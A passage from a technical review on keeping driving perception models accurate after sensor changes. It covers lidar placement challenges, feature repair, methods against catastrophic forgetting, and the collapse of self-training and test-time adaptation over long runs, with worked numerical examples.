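More varied images alone were almost useless. The same tyre position in the image means a different distance for each camera height, so a network with no information about which camera took the picture cannot determine the right distance, however many examples it is trained on. A company that plans to mix recordings from several rigs, or to redraw old ones, should check that its detector receives the camera's geometry in a form it can use.

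### Lidars in new positions

The sensor-placement track of *The RoboSense Challenge* used simulated data to test lidar detectors on unfamiliar mounting positions. The organisers' baseline, a lidar-only BEVFusion, scored 0.605 mAP, and the winning entry scored 0.784.

The winners wanted to stop the detector from relying on each point's exact coordinates, which change when the lidar moves. They described each small group of points by its average position and spread, so that the network would learn the shapes of objects. They used this detector up to 30 metres and an ordinary one for the sparser points beyond. Each detector processed ten altered copies of every frame, and the resulting twenty runs per frame are a heavy load for a computer in a car. The ranking depended almost entirely on mAP, and the winning entry's average speed error was 2.57 metres per second, compared with 0.58 for the runner-up,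 a difference that could matter a great deal to a planner.

Much of the improvement may have little to do with sensor placement. The third-placed team, Smartqiu, reported that merging several lidar sweeps into one denser cloud, which helps a detector wherever the lidar is mounted, raised its score from 0.605 to 0.729. Adding training data from several mounting positions then raised it only to 0.743. The runner-up, Point Loom, reported that its method reduced the gap between familiar and changed positions from 24.9 to 15.8 mAP points, which is still large.

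Another entry, PlaceRecover, applies the virtual-camera idea to lidar. A network converts each point cloud into what a lidar in a standard central position would have recorded, and BEVFusion then processes the result. The combination scored 0.726. The network has to fill in surfaces that the real lidar did not hit, so a team using it would need to check whether it adds nonexistent objects or removes small real ones.

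### Repairing features inside a frozen detector

The methods so far usually involve training the detector at least once with the conversion in place. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, leave a finished detector's weights untouched. They insert small networks between the camera and lidar encoders and the part of the detector that combines their features. The repair for camera features *C* is

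*C*′ = *C* + γ · *R*(*C*)

Here *R* is the small network and γ is a set of scaling factors, one for each channel. The factors start at zero, so at first the detector behaves exactly as before. Training adjusts only *R* and γ, using the detector's ordinary loss on artificially damaged images and point clouds. The lidar repair is similar but adds a weighted mix of several corrections.

The team tested the repair on Focals Conv-F, a detector that combines a camera with lidar, under 20 kinds of simulated damage at five levels of severity. The average score for cars rose from 73.7 to 77.0. The largest gains were in bad weather, where the score rose from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow and from 42.0 to 62.2 in rain. On undamaged data, the score stayed at about 86. The repair added 0.1 million weights to the detector's 47.5 million, and 3.5 milliseconds to the 43.5 milliseconds it took per frame.

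The benefit was smaller for MoME, a detector designed to withstand sensor failures. Its average mAP under moderate damage rose from 62.2 to 63.2, but its score on undamaged data fell from 71.2 to 70.7. Results improved for 11 of 21 kinds of damage and got slightly worse for the other ten. The repair did not help when the lidar data were missing altogether. Thai and colleagues expected this, because the repair can only correct information that is still present.

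The experiments assume that the sensors are correctly calibrated and positioned as they were in training, so they do not cover a new sensor position. The camera repair also seems poorly suited to a new lens, because each correction draws only on neighbouring points in the feature map, and recognising that a whole pedestrian looks too small usually requires information from a wider area. The approach is more promising for a dirty lens or a noisy lidar on an existing vehicle, although real snow may be harder to repair than simulated snow.

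### What still needs testing

Freezing the detector's weights does not keep its old test results valid. Once γ is no longer zero, the later layers receive different features and the output can get worse, as MoME's ten small losses show. However, engineers can set γ back to zero and recover the original detector exactly. Virtual cameras change every image before it reaches the network, so the team also has to test for stretched pedestrians and for errors where images from two cameras meet.

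Converted recordings could supply some of the test material. *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo system that turns ordinary dashcam video into the images of eight cameras and a matching lidar point cloud. The team reconstructed about 100,000 ten-second scenes from Waymo's own recordings, rendered what a dashcam would have filmed, and trained a generative model to produce the Waymo sensor data from the dashcam view. This could give a company examples of crashes and near misses that its own fleet rarely records. But a single dashcam does not show what is behind or beside the car, so the model has to invent much of the surroundings.

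When 26 people compared images from three methods, they ranked the system's images first more than 80 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that a detector will respond to the images as it would to real ones. For that, Wang and colleagues offer only example pictures, in which a vehicle detector and a segmentation model gave similar results on real and generated data. They also consider it essential to evaluate driving systems separately for each vehicle type, even when the systems were trained on data from many types.

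The Mercedes-Benz experiment suggests a stricter check that a team can run before relying on converted recordings. The team redraws some of them from the original camera position and compares its detector's scores on the real and redrawn versions, which requires no new labels. If the scores differ as much as BEVDet's did, the converted data can't serve as evidence about that detector. A small difference would show only that the redrawing is sound near the old viewpoint, so the team would still need some labelled recordings from the new vehicle.

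## Why does fine-tuning damage old abilities, and which methods limit the damage?

Converted recordings reduce how much new data a team has to label, but most teams will still fine-tune on some recordings from the new vehicle. Because the fine-tuning loss doesn't include the old data, training can change weights that the detector relies on at night or for detecting distant cyclists. A change does more harm if the loss on the old data rises steeply around the old weights.

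### Equal steps, unequal costs

Let θ<sub>0</sub> stand for the deployed model's weights and *d* for the change that fine-tuning makes to them, with one number per weight. A standard approximation, the Taylor expansion, gives the loss on the old data after the change:

*L*<sub>old</sub>(θ<sub>0</sub> + *d*) ≈ *L*<sub>old</sub>(θ<sub>0</sub>) + *g* · *d* + ½ *d* · *H* · *d*

Here *g* is the slope of the old loss and *H* is its curvature, a table of numbers describing how quickly the slope changes in each direction. The original training ended near a minimum, where the slope is close to zero, so the middle term is negligible and the old loss rises by about ½ *d* · *H* · *d*.

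Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, which are both 0 after the original training, and the old loss has a curvature of 10 along *a* and 0.1 along *b*. Changing the weights raises the old loss by ½(10*a*² + 0.1*b*²). Changing *a* by 1 therefore raises it by 5, while changing *b* by 1 raises it by 0.05. Doubling either change quadruples the increase.

Fine-tuning ignores these curvatures. Suppose the loss on the new data is ½(*a* + *b* − 1)², so that any pair of weights adding up to 1 fits the new data perfectly. The slope is the same for both weights, so training moves them equally until each reaches 0.5, and the old loss rises by 1.26. Setting *a* to 0 and *b* to 1 would have fitted the new data just as well and raised the old loss by only 0.05. Many methods for limiting forgetting try to steer training toward solutions of this second kind:

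| Method | *a* | *b* | Rise in old loss | New loss (0.5 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on new data only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 0 |
| Average the old and fine-tuned weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Penalise changes to both weights equally | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Train on old and new data together | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Change only the flat weight, *b* | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 |

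A real detector's *H* is too large to write down in full. The CenterPoint model that Tanaka and colleagues used has about 5 million weights, so its *H* would have about 25 trillion entries. Researchers can still estimate the largest curvature. *Revitalizing the Beginning* (Wang and Deng, 2026), a study of combining models, reports a value of 8.6 for a fine-tuned image classifier. A step of length 0.1 in the direction of largest curvature would raise that classifier's loss by about 0.04. The approximation also becomes unreliable once the weights have moved far from the minimum.

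### Distorted features and overwritten averages

Fine-tuning can also leave a network's output layer poorly matched to its features, a problem described in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022). A new output layer starts with random weights, and its early errors cause large changes to the features of images like the new training data. The features of other images change much less, so the trained output layer no longer suits them. Across ten datasets, retraining the whole network gave about 2 points higher accuracy on familiar kinds of image than training only the output layer, but about 7 points lower accuracy on shifted ones. A team that changes only the sensors can keep the old output layer, which should make this problem milder.

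A third cause is a change in the statistics that batch normalisation layers store separately from the network's weights. Many networks contain these layers, which subtract a stored average from each feature and divide by a stored standard deviation. During training, the software usually updates both values after every batch, even if the learning rate is tiny. With a common setting, each batch contributes 10 percent of the updated average, so less than a tenth of the old average remains after 22 batches.

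Suppose a feature averages 5 on the old lidar and 3 on the new one, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. Normalising with the old average turns a typical old input of 5 into 0. With the new average it becomes 2, so later layers receive unfamiliar values even if every weight is unchanged. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the stored average and standard deviation or by keeping a separate pair for each sensor, which takes only two numbers per feature.

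An experiment in medical imaging suggests that some lost abilities remain in the network. In *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026), Pandey, Kumar and colleagues trained a model on one set of scans after another, with five labelled examples per new class. Its average Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with the correct regions, was 0.329 after several rounds of mostly CT scans. It fell to 0.025 after a round of MRI brain scans, then rose to 0.324 after another round of CT. The four classes added in that last round cannot account for the recovery, because even if the model had segmented them perfectly, the other 33 classes must have averaged at least 0.24. Overwritten normalisation values could produce this pattern, but Pandey and colleagues did not test that explanation.

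### Back to the old lidar

The direct way to measure forgetting is to retest the updated model on the old test data. Backward transfer is the updated model's accuracy on those data minus the old model's, so a negative value means a loss. For a sensor change, the cleanest test would be to fine-tune a lidar detector on data from a new lidar, keep the labelling rules the same, and retest it on data from the old lidar. Such tests are hard to find. Tanaka and colleagues had suitable data but tested each model only on the vehicle it was tuned for.

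Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Knowledge Transfer under Domain and Label Shifts*, came fairly close. They trained networks to classify single objects cut out of Waymo's lidar data, trained them further on nuScenes or another dataset, Argoverse 2, and retested them on Waymo. The second round of training included distillation, a protective method that penalises departures from the old model's outputs. These are the results on Waymo for two networks before and after training on nuScenes, in percent:

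| Class | PointNet++ before | PointNet++ after | Point Transformer before | Point Transformer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 98.5 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.3 |
| Pedestrians | 99.4 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 96.7 |
| Cyclists | 88.8 | 38.1 | 92.1 | 81.7 |

PointNet++ lost 16.8 points on average, nearly all of them on cyclists. The new lidar may be one reason, but the labels and the number of examples also differed. Waymo labels a bicycle only when someone is riding it, whereas nuScenes also labels parked ones, and the nuScenes training set contained 433 bicycles, compared with 23,542 cyclists from Waymo. In another test within nuScenes, where only the labels became finer, accuracy on the old task sometimes rose. This suggests that finer labels alone do little harm, but the test kept the same definition of a bicycle, so it doesn't rule out the change in definition as a cause of the loss.

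The test was also easier than real driving in some ways. Lee and colleagues thinned the Waymo data from 64 beams to 32, which made the two lidars more alike, and left out objects with fewer than 64 points. Those sparse objects may be most at risk. *CL3DOD* (2026) presents a method for adding new classes to a lidar detector without losing the old ones. The method greatly reduced forgetting, but the detector still missed some objects from the old classes, particularly distant ones with few points.

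### Replay

Replay mixes stored old examples into the new training data. The loss becomes

*L* = *L*<sub>new</sub> + μ · *L*<sub>stored</sub>

where μ sets the weight of the old examples. The team has to keep recordings and labels, and training takes longer because there is more to process.

Keeping a small set of old examples can prevent most of the loss. When Lee and colleagues added 3,000 Waymo objects (1,000 from each class, or 0.3 percent of the Waymo training set) to the distillation described above, PointNet++'s average loss fell from 16.8 to 2.1 points.

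The same store made another version of PointNet++, trained with a different loss function called dot regression, lose 58.3 points instead of 44.3. Without the store, the second round of training had already reduced this version's accuracy on Waymo vehicles from 99.7 to 27.0 percent. Lee and colleagues attribute its weakness to dot regression giving all objects of a class almost the same features. The features of old and new vehicles then overlap, so learning to separate cars from trucks and buses disturbs what the network had learned about vehicles in general.

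It is safer to deliberately include rare and dangerous situations in the stored examples, because a random sample can miss them. Suppose 20 of 21,000 old frames show a child half hidden by a parked car. A random tenth of the frames has a 12 percent chance of containing none of those 20, and a random hundredth has an 82 percent chance.

Replay can't resolve a contradiction between old and new data. In the earlier lens example, the same apparent height meant 40 metres through the old lens and 20 through the new one. Unless the network also receives the camera's geometry or some other clue to the distance, training it with squared error on equal numbers of both cases makes it predict 30 metres, which is wrong for both lenses.

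### Penalties and gradient projection

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, replaces the old data with a penalty on changes to important weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues published it in 2017. The loss is

*L* = *L*<sub>new</sub> + (λ/2) Σ<sub>i</sub> *F*<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>0,i</sub>)²

where *F*<sub>i</sub>, the Fisher information, measures how strongly weight *i* affects the model's predictions on the old data. It serves as an estimate of that weight's curvature. With exact curvatures and λ = 1, EWC gives the same result in the two-weight example as training on old and new data together. It stores two numbers per weight, or about 40 megabytes for a detector with 5 million weights. The team has to calculate *F* while it still has the old data.

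EWC does much worse in practice. In Lee and colleagues' lidar tests, it was no better than plain fine-tuning and sometimes worse, and its results varied greatly with λ.

One likely reason is that EWC treats each weight separately. Suppose the old loss depends on the sum of 100 weights and has a curvature of 10 with respect to each one. If every weight rises by 0.01, the sum rises by 1 and the old loss by 5. EWC calculates the loss increase from each change separately and adds them up to get 0.05, which is a hundred times too low.

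Gradient projection takes combinations of weights into account. If a layer multiplies its inputs *x* by a weight matrix *W*, a change Δ*W* leaves the output for an old input untouched when Δ*W* · *x* = 0. Before fine-tuning, the team records the main directions *U* in which the layer's old inputs vary. It then removes from every update the part that acts on those directions:

Δ*W*′ = Δ*W*(*I* − *UU*<sup>T</sup>)

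For a layer with 256 inputs and 100 protected directions, gradient projection requires storing 25,600 numbers and leaves 156 directions free for new learning. A new sensor still records streets, cars and people, so much of its data may fall within the protected directions, and the network may adapt poorly as a result. Lee and colleagues did not test gradient projection, so their results don't show how it would perform after a change of lidar.

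### Distillation from the old model

Li and Hoiem's *Learning without Forgetting* introduced the form of distillation that Lee and colleagues used. The new model has to fit the new labels while its outputs on the new data stay close to the old model's:

*L* = *L*<sub>new</sub> + λ · difference(old outputs, new outputs)

Distillation requires no old data, but a copy of the old model has to process every training example. In Lee and colleagues' tests, distillation generally preserved more accuracy on Waymo than plain fine-tuning did.

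Distillation is risky after a sensor change because the old model may be wrong about the new data. If a new lens makes the old model place a pedestrian at 40 metres instead of 20, distillation penalises the new model for giving the right distance. A team could apply the penalty only to outputs that the new sensor should not affect, such as an object's class, or only to stored recordings from the old sensor. Distillation on new data also protects only the behaviour those data cover, so daytime recordings do little to preserve how the old model behaved at night.

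### Adapters and separate models

An adapter leaves the old weights fixed and trains a small addition. In a low-rank update, the new weight matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices. A 256 by 256 matrix has 65,536 weights, while an update of rank 4 has 2,048, or about 3 percent. As with the feature repair by Thai and colleagues, engineers can switch the addition off and recover the old model exactly.

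Separate adapters suit a fleet with several vehicle types because each vehicle's software can know which sensors it carries and load the matching adapter. Performance on the old vehicle then doesn't drop. Weather is harder to handle this way. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes a system that identifies the driving conditions from the image and then uses a separate model for them. If it misidentifies the conditions, it uses the wrong model, and every new condition adds another model.

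On the new vehicle, however, the adapter is always on, and the detector may still get worse at rare situations. Training only a few weights does not guarantee that the damage will be small. In the two-weight example, an adapter that changed only *a* would raise the old loss by 5, while one of the same size that changed only *b* would raise it by 0.05. Freezing whole layers, as Tanaka and colleagues did, has the same limitation. Pandey and colleagues found that freezing most layers hindered new learning, while training all of them disrupted what the model had learned before.

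### Averaging the weights

A team can also mix the old and fine-tuned weights:

θ = (1 − α)θ<sub>old</sub> + αθ<sub>new</sub>

Halfway between the old and fine-tuned weights, the two-weight model keeps three quarters of its improvement on the new data. It has only a quarter of the damage, because the damage grows with the square of the distance from the old weights. Averaging requires a copy of the old weights but adds no computing time in the vehicle. A team can try several values of the mixing proportion α without further training and test each on old and new data.

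Merging works less well in real networks. Wang and Deng tested three ways of merging models, and the merged models did poorly on the newest task. They also split ImageNet-R, a set of images in many artistic styles, into ten groups of classes and trained on one group after another. When every earlier model was stored, the three methods reached between 82.9 and 83.3 percent accuracy. Without the stored models, they reached between 77.1 and 80.1 percent. Wang and Deng's own method, which uses the current data to search for a good mixture, reached 83.2 percent without the stored models. A company that archives every release already has the earlier models, so it may gain little from this more elaborate method.

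*APCoTTA* (2025), a method for lidar data recorded from aircraft, averages weights during training. After each batch, it moves a random selection of them part of the way back to their original values.

### Rewarding answers close to the old model's

Reinforcement fine-tuning works with models that answer in text. The model produces several answers for each image, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Because the model learns from answers it already tends to give, its behaviour usually changes less than when it is trained to reproduce supplied labels.

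Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, noticed that equally correct answers could depart from the previous model's behaviour by very different amounts. When they rewarded only the answers that departed least, forgetting fell, and when they rewarded only those that departed most, it rose. Their method, RaPO, therefore adds a bonus for staying close:

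*R* = *R*<sub>task</sub> + 0.5 · e<sup>−20*D*</sup>

*D* is the average increase, per piece of text, in the log probability the model gives its answer, compared with the previous model. Negative values count as zero. If two correct answers each earn a task reward of 1 and have *D* values of 0.01 and 0.1, their total rewards are 1.41 and 1.07. RaPO also smooths the scale of the rewards from one task to the next.

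Lou and colleagues tested it on Qwen2-VL, a model that processes images and text, with at most five labelled images per class in each round. The table gives the average drop in points from the best score on each earlier task to its final score.

| Method | New classes each time (ImageNet-R, ten tasks) | Same classes, six picture styles (DomainNet) | Object detection, same classes, four picture styles |
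|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 39.83 | 1.34 | 0.55 |
| EWC | 37.75 | 1.28 | 0.61 |
| Distillation | 26.82 | 1.75 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning | 20.02 | 0.31 | 1.18 |
| RaPO | 4.69 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

RaPO helped most when new classes kept arriving. In the detection test with changing styles, it lost slightly more than plain fine-tuning, but all the differences in that column are small compared with the variation between runs. Its final average precision was still higher (37.2 versus 34.6).

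RaPO keeps a copy of the previous model and generates eight answers for every training example. The models have 2 billion weights for classification and 7 billion for detection. CenterPoint does not produce alternative answers with probabilities, so a team could not apply RaPO to it without substantial changes.

### Does a fixed set of labels prevent forgetting?

All the methods in that table lost much less when the classes stayed the same. Lou and colleagues explain that learning new classes makes a model start to confuse them with old ones, but seeing only familiar classes in a new style does not. This is encouraging for sensor updates, which usually don't change the classes.

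The losses may also be small partly because the model received little training. It was trained on five images for each of DomainNet's 345 classes, or about 1,700 images per style, and went through them only twice. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (Kong, Oh and Shin, 2026) compares its method with eight others on the full DomainNet dataset, and those eight lost between 2.0 and 24.3 points. The models also differ, so the amount of data cannot explain the whole difference in losses.

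The comparison also included CDDB-Hard, in which a model must tell real images from fake ones as the source of the fakes changes. The table gives final accuracy and forgetting for five of the nine methods.

| Method | DomainNet accuracy | DomainNet forgetting | CDDB-Hard accuracy | CDDB-Hard forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUCT | 66.4 | 4.1 | 71.2 | 39.0 |
| MoE | 63.6 | 17.9 | 81.4 | 8.3 |
| Kong and colleagues | 61.8 | 4.0 | 79.4 | 6.7 |
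| SOYO | 51.2 | 2.0 | 78.3 | 2.4 |
| DIDD | 9.4 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.7 |

DUCT was the most accurate method on DomainNet but had by far the worst forgetting on CDDB-Hard, even though that benchmark has the same two classes throughout. Its reported forgetting of 39.0 points does not quite fit Kong and colleagues' formulas. Final accuracy averaged 71.2 percent over five domains, so the first four must have averaged at least 64 percent. A 39-point drop would then require an average peak accuracy of 103 percent. Kong and colleagues may have averaged accuracy and forgetting differently. The exact size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but DUCT clearly did badly on CDDB-Hard.

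A low forgetting score means little by itself. For example, DIDD lost only 4.8 points on DomainNet because it had hardly learned anything in the first place.

Road scenes can be much harder when the place and the classes change together. Pandey and colleagues trained SAM, a large segmentation model, on ten classes from American roads, then five more from Indian roads, and finally another five from both. They used ten labelled examples per new class. The mIoU over all classes seen so far fell from 66.0 to 32.6 and then to 30.8.

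Part of that fall reflects poor learning of the new classes, but SAM also lost at least 17 points on the original ten. Even if it had scored zero on all five classes added in the first update, its average on the original ten would have been only 48.9. Pandey and colleagues' protective method raised the later scores to only 33.2 and 31.2.

CLAD is closer to an ordinary driving update because its classes stay the same. According to *Online Analytic Exemplar-Free Continual Learning with Large Models* (2024), CLAD divides 20,000 labelled images from vehicles in four cities into three days and three nights. A model trains on these six parts in order and is tested after each one. *AR-TTA* (2023) describes the classification version, which uses cut-out images of single objects from six classes. Place, time of day and weather all change, but CLAD does not isolate the effect of a new sensor. It also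 discards objects smaller than 1,024 pixels, which excludes many distant ones, as Lee and colleagues' lidar test also does. *ContinualDrive* (2026) is a benchmark for updates to driving planners, not perception models.

### Would keeping the old data be enough?

Most of these methods arguably solve a problem that a team can avoid by keeping its labelled recordings. Training on all the data together prevents the forgetting that comes from learning in sequence, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that even a small sample can help a lot.

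The data also takes little storage space. A lidar frame with 100,000 points takes about 1.6 megabytes, and six compressed photographs might add 1.2. At that size, the 21,000 labelled frames that TIER IV recorded with its taxi would take about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

The strongest objection to replay is that a team may not have access to the old data. Kong and colleagues point out that replay raises privacy concerns and is impossible when a team isn't allowed to keep old images. *APCoTTA* also assumes that privacy and storage limits make the original data unavailable. A company that sells software to hospitals may have to return or delete the scans it trained on, and a buyer of a finished detector may never have had the training data.

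Limited storage is a weaker reason not to keep old images. *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises researchers not to assume unlimited memory, which makes sense for a robot that learns on board, but a company that trains in a data centre has far more storage. Some methods that avoid storing images also take up a lot of space. By the end of the DomainNet test, DUCT had accumulated nearly 5 gigabytes, enough for about 24,000 photographs of 0.2 megabytes each, while Kong and colleagues' own method needed only 14 megabytes.

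Training time depends on how much old data the team uses. Adding all 21,000 taxi frames to TIER IV's 13,000 bus frames would make each pass through the data about 2.6 times as long. Adding a tenth of the taxi frames would make it 16 percent longer.

For a company that owns its recordings, the sceptic is largely right, and replaying a carefully chosen set of them is the sensible default. Distillation, adapters and averaging are more useful to teams that have the old model but not its data. However, keeping all the data does not guarantee that every old ability survives. Tanaka and colleagues' detector was worse at finding pedestrians on the taxi after joint training than after training on the taxi data alone.

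## What happens when a model keeps training on its own unlabelled data?

Replay and joint training both need labels, and conditions can change faster than people can label new data. A car driving in heavy snow for the first time needs a better detector the same day.

Some systems train the model on its own predictions. Accuracy often rises at first, but mistakes in the predictions feed into later training, and after a long run the model can be far worse than if it had never been retrained.

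### Two procedures

Self-training usually takes place in a data centre, on stored recordings:

1. The deployed model processes the new recordings.
2. The software keeps every prediction above a confidence cut-off as a pseudo-label.
3. The model trains on these labels, usually with slightly altered copies of the recordings.
4. The updated model labels the recordings again, and the cycle repeats.

Test-time adaptation takes place while the model is in use. Tent, a widely used method from 2021, adjusts only the batch normalisation layers. Once these layers have normalised a feature, they multiply it by a scale and add a shift, both learned in training. For each batch of images, Tent does the following:

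1. It calculates the average and standard deviation from this batch instead of using the stored values.
2. It computes the entropy of each prediction.
3. It changes the scales and shifts slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy.

The next batch starts from the changed scales and shifts. The entropy of a prediction is

*H* = −Σ<sub>c</sub> *p*<sub>c</sub> ln *p*<sub>c</sub>

where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the probability the model gives to class *c*. A prediction of 70 percent cyclist and 30 percent pedestrian has an entropy of 0.61. At 90 and 10 percent, the entropy is 0.33. Lowering it makes the model more confident in the answer it already favours, which helps if that answer is usually right. If the object is really a pedestrian, the step strengthens the error. The formula contains no true label, so a model that assigns every image to the same class with full confidence reaches the lowest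 possible entropy, zero.

### How a missed class disappears

Suppose the new recordings contain 1,000 cars and 1,000 cyclists, and the cut-off is 0.6. The detector's confidence averages 0.70 for cars and 0.65 for cyclists, and individual objects are spread evenly up to 0.2 above and below these averages. Three quarters of the cars then pass the cut-off, but only 62.5 percent of the cyclists. The next round of training treats the rest as background. If the retrained detector's average confidence in each class equals the share of its objects that received a label, the numbers develop like this:

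| Round | Cars labelled | Cyclists labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 625 |
| 2 | 875 | 563 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 406 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 |

Here, classes that start with an average confidence above 0.67 gain labels each round, and those that start below it lose labels. The effect is weaker in real training, and engineers can reduce it further by leaving doubtful objects out of the loss instead of treating them as background.

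Real detectors show a related weakness. In camera-based 3D detection, *Adaptive Dual Uncertainty Optimization* (2025) found that minimising entropy gives too little guidance on objects with low scores, so the detector misses them. Directly minimising depth uncertainty can make the model collapse. In TIER IV's failed trial, pseudo-labels from a larger detector also harmed detection of pedestrians and bicycles the most.

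### Collapse over long runs

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) showed that short tests can miss a collapse, defined as accuracy falling below that of the unchanged model. The researchers ran an image classifier on photographs with gradually changing disturbances, such as fog turning to rain. Each run had 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

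| Method | Usual test | Long test, easy | Long test, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 |
| New averages and standard deviations only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 |

ETA trains the model to lower the entropy of its predictions, but skips repetitive images and those the model is uncertain about. EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. RDumb runs ETA but restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. It beat every more elaborate method in the comparison. On the usual test, ETA had looked second best. Recalculating only the averages and standard deviations never caused a collapse, because nothing carries over from one batch to the next.

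Many methods try to stabilise training with two copies of the model. A "teacher" produces the pseudo-labels and a "student" learns from them. After each step, the teacher moves slightly toward the student:

θ<sub>teacher</sub> ← βθ<sub>teacher</sub> + (1 − β)θ<sub>student</sub>

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* why using an averaged teacher only delays the problem. If the teacher keeps a fraction β of its weights at each step, its starting weights make up β<sup>*n*</sup> of the average after *n* steps. With the usual β of 0.999, that is 37 percent after 1,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 5,000. The rest comes from students that learned from imperfect labels, which makes the teacher worse, and it then produces worse labels for the next student.

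Freezing the teacher breaks this loop. In a test that repeated a sequence of disturbances 20 times, one simple method scored 7.9 percent with a moving teacher and 31.3 percent with a frozen one, while the unadapted model scored 18.0 percent. But a frozen teacher can also limit the student's improvement. On the same test, CoTTA, another method, scored 52.8 percent with its moving teacher and 35.4 percent with a frozen one. When Sójka and colleagues extended the test to 100 repetitions, even a version of CoTTA with a slower-moving teacher scored well below the version with a frozen teacher.

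Periodic resets still perform well against newer methods. In a comparison by Sójka and colleagues across five long tests, RDumb, which periodically resets the model, had the best average score with batches of 64, at 53.3 percent. With batches of ten, a method with a frozen teacher came first, with 48.8 percent to RDumb's 46.2.

In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran several recent methods on Press and colleagues' long test. PALM, from 2025, scored 1.6 percent on the easy level, compared with 33.9 percent for the unchanged model. ReservoirTTA, also from 2025, combined with an adaptation method called ROID, scored 50.9, 40.9 and 13.7 percent on the easy, medium and hard levels. ROID with periodic resets scored 49.7, 40.1 and 15.4 percent.

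Lim and colleagues' own method resets the model when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, and restores only the layers nearest the output unless the problem is severe. With ROID, it scored 51.4, 42.8 and 22.2 percent. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, resets when the predictions drift, and also gained two to three points over fixed resets on the medium level. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports beating periodic resets without using them, in tests where the same conditions keep returning. But in Lim and colleagues' rerun, its method scored only 36.9 percent on the easy level. The strongest results on this benchmark therefore still come from resetting the model, but at better-chosen times than a fixed schedule provides.

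### Lidar detectors

These long tests all use image classifiers. For lidar, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *MOS*, adapt a 3D detector with the help of several stored copies of itself:

1. The detector trains on its own labels for the first five batches, and the software saves a copy after each.
2. For every later batch, the software compares the copies' boxes and features, then averages the copies' weights into one combined model.
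3. The combined model labels the batch, and the current detector trains on those labels for one step.
4. After every 112 batches, the current detector replaces the most redundant copy.

Each copy's share of the average comes from *w* = *G*<sup>−1</sup>**1**/*K*, where *G* is a table of how similar each pair of copies is, **1** is a column of ones and *K* is the number of copies. If two of three copies have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the third, the third gets about half and the other two about a quarter each, after scaling so that the shares add up to 1. With this weighting, MOS scored 64.2 for cars on KITTI, an older driving dataset from Germany, compared with 45.9 when the latest five copies counted equally.

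*FIND* (Li, Hu and Duan, 2026) describes another method, which splits the shape of each detected object into components, from broad outline to fine detail, and learns which ones stay stable. The software removes points dominated by unstable components, and one copy of the detector then labels the objects. A second copy learns to give the same answer when the software deliberately disturbs the unstable components.

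The table shows average precision in their tests. A predicted box for a car counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box by at least 70 percent.

| Change of dataset | Lidar beams | Class | No adaptation | Tent | MOS | FIND | Trained on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | 64 to 64 | Cars | 26.7 | 34.6 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 73.5 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 32 to 64 | Cars | 13.8 | 19.3 | 51.1 | 54.7 | 73.5 |
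| Waymo to nuScenes | 64 to 32 | Cars | 17.2 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 34.9 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 64 to 32 | Pedestrians | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 18.9 |

The large gain in the first row probably comes mostly from adjusting to smaller cars and has little to do with the sensor. In slides on MOS, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the average car length as 4.7 metres in Waymo and 3.9 in KITTI. A centred box that is 4.7 metres long and 10 percent too wide and too high overlaps a 3.9-metre car by 69 percent and fails. Chen and colleagues also tested a method that only rescales the cars in the training data to the new average size, and it raised the score from 27.5 to 59.2, compared with 64.2 for MOS.

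Rescaling added only three points in the move from nuScenes to KITTI, so the gains there must have another source. KITTI's lidar has more beams, which may give the detector enough clear objects to learn from. When the number of beams fell from 64 to 32, neither method helped much. Conventional self-training with several passes through the data reached only 20.2 for cars. The detector's pedestrian score was 0.8, so it had almost no correct pedestrian labels to start from. A team that moves to a sparser lidar will therefore probably need human labels.

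Speed is another obstacle. A lidar that turns ten times a second leaves 100 milliseconds per point cloud. Li and colleagues measured 88 for Tent, 194 for FIND and 3,088 for MOS on a powerful desktop graphics card. (Chen and colleagues' own measurements put MOS only about a quarter of a second above the average of the other methods, so the implementation and hardware evidently matter.)

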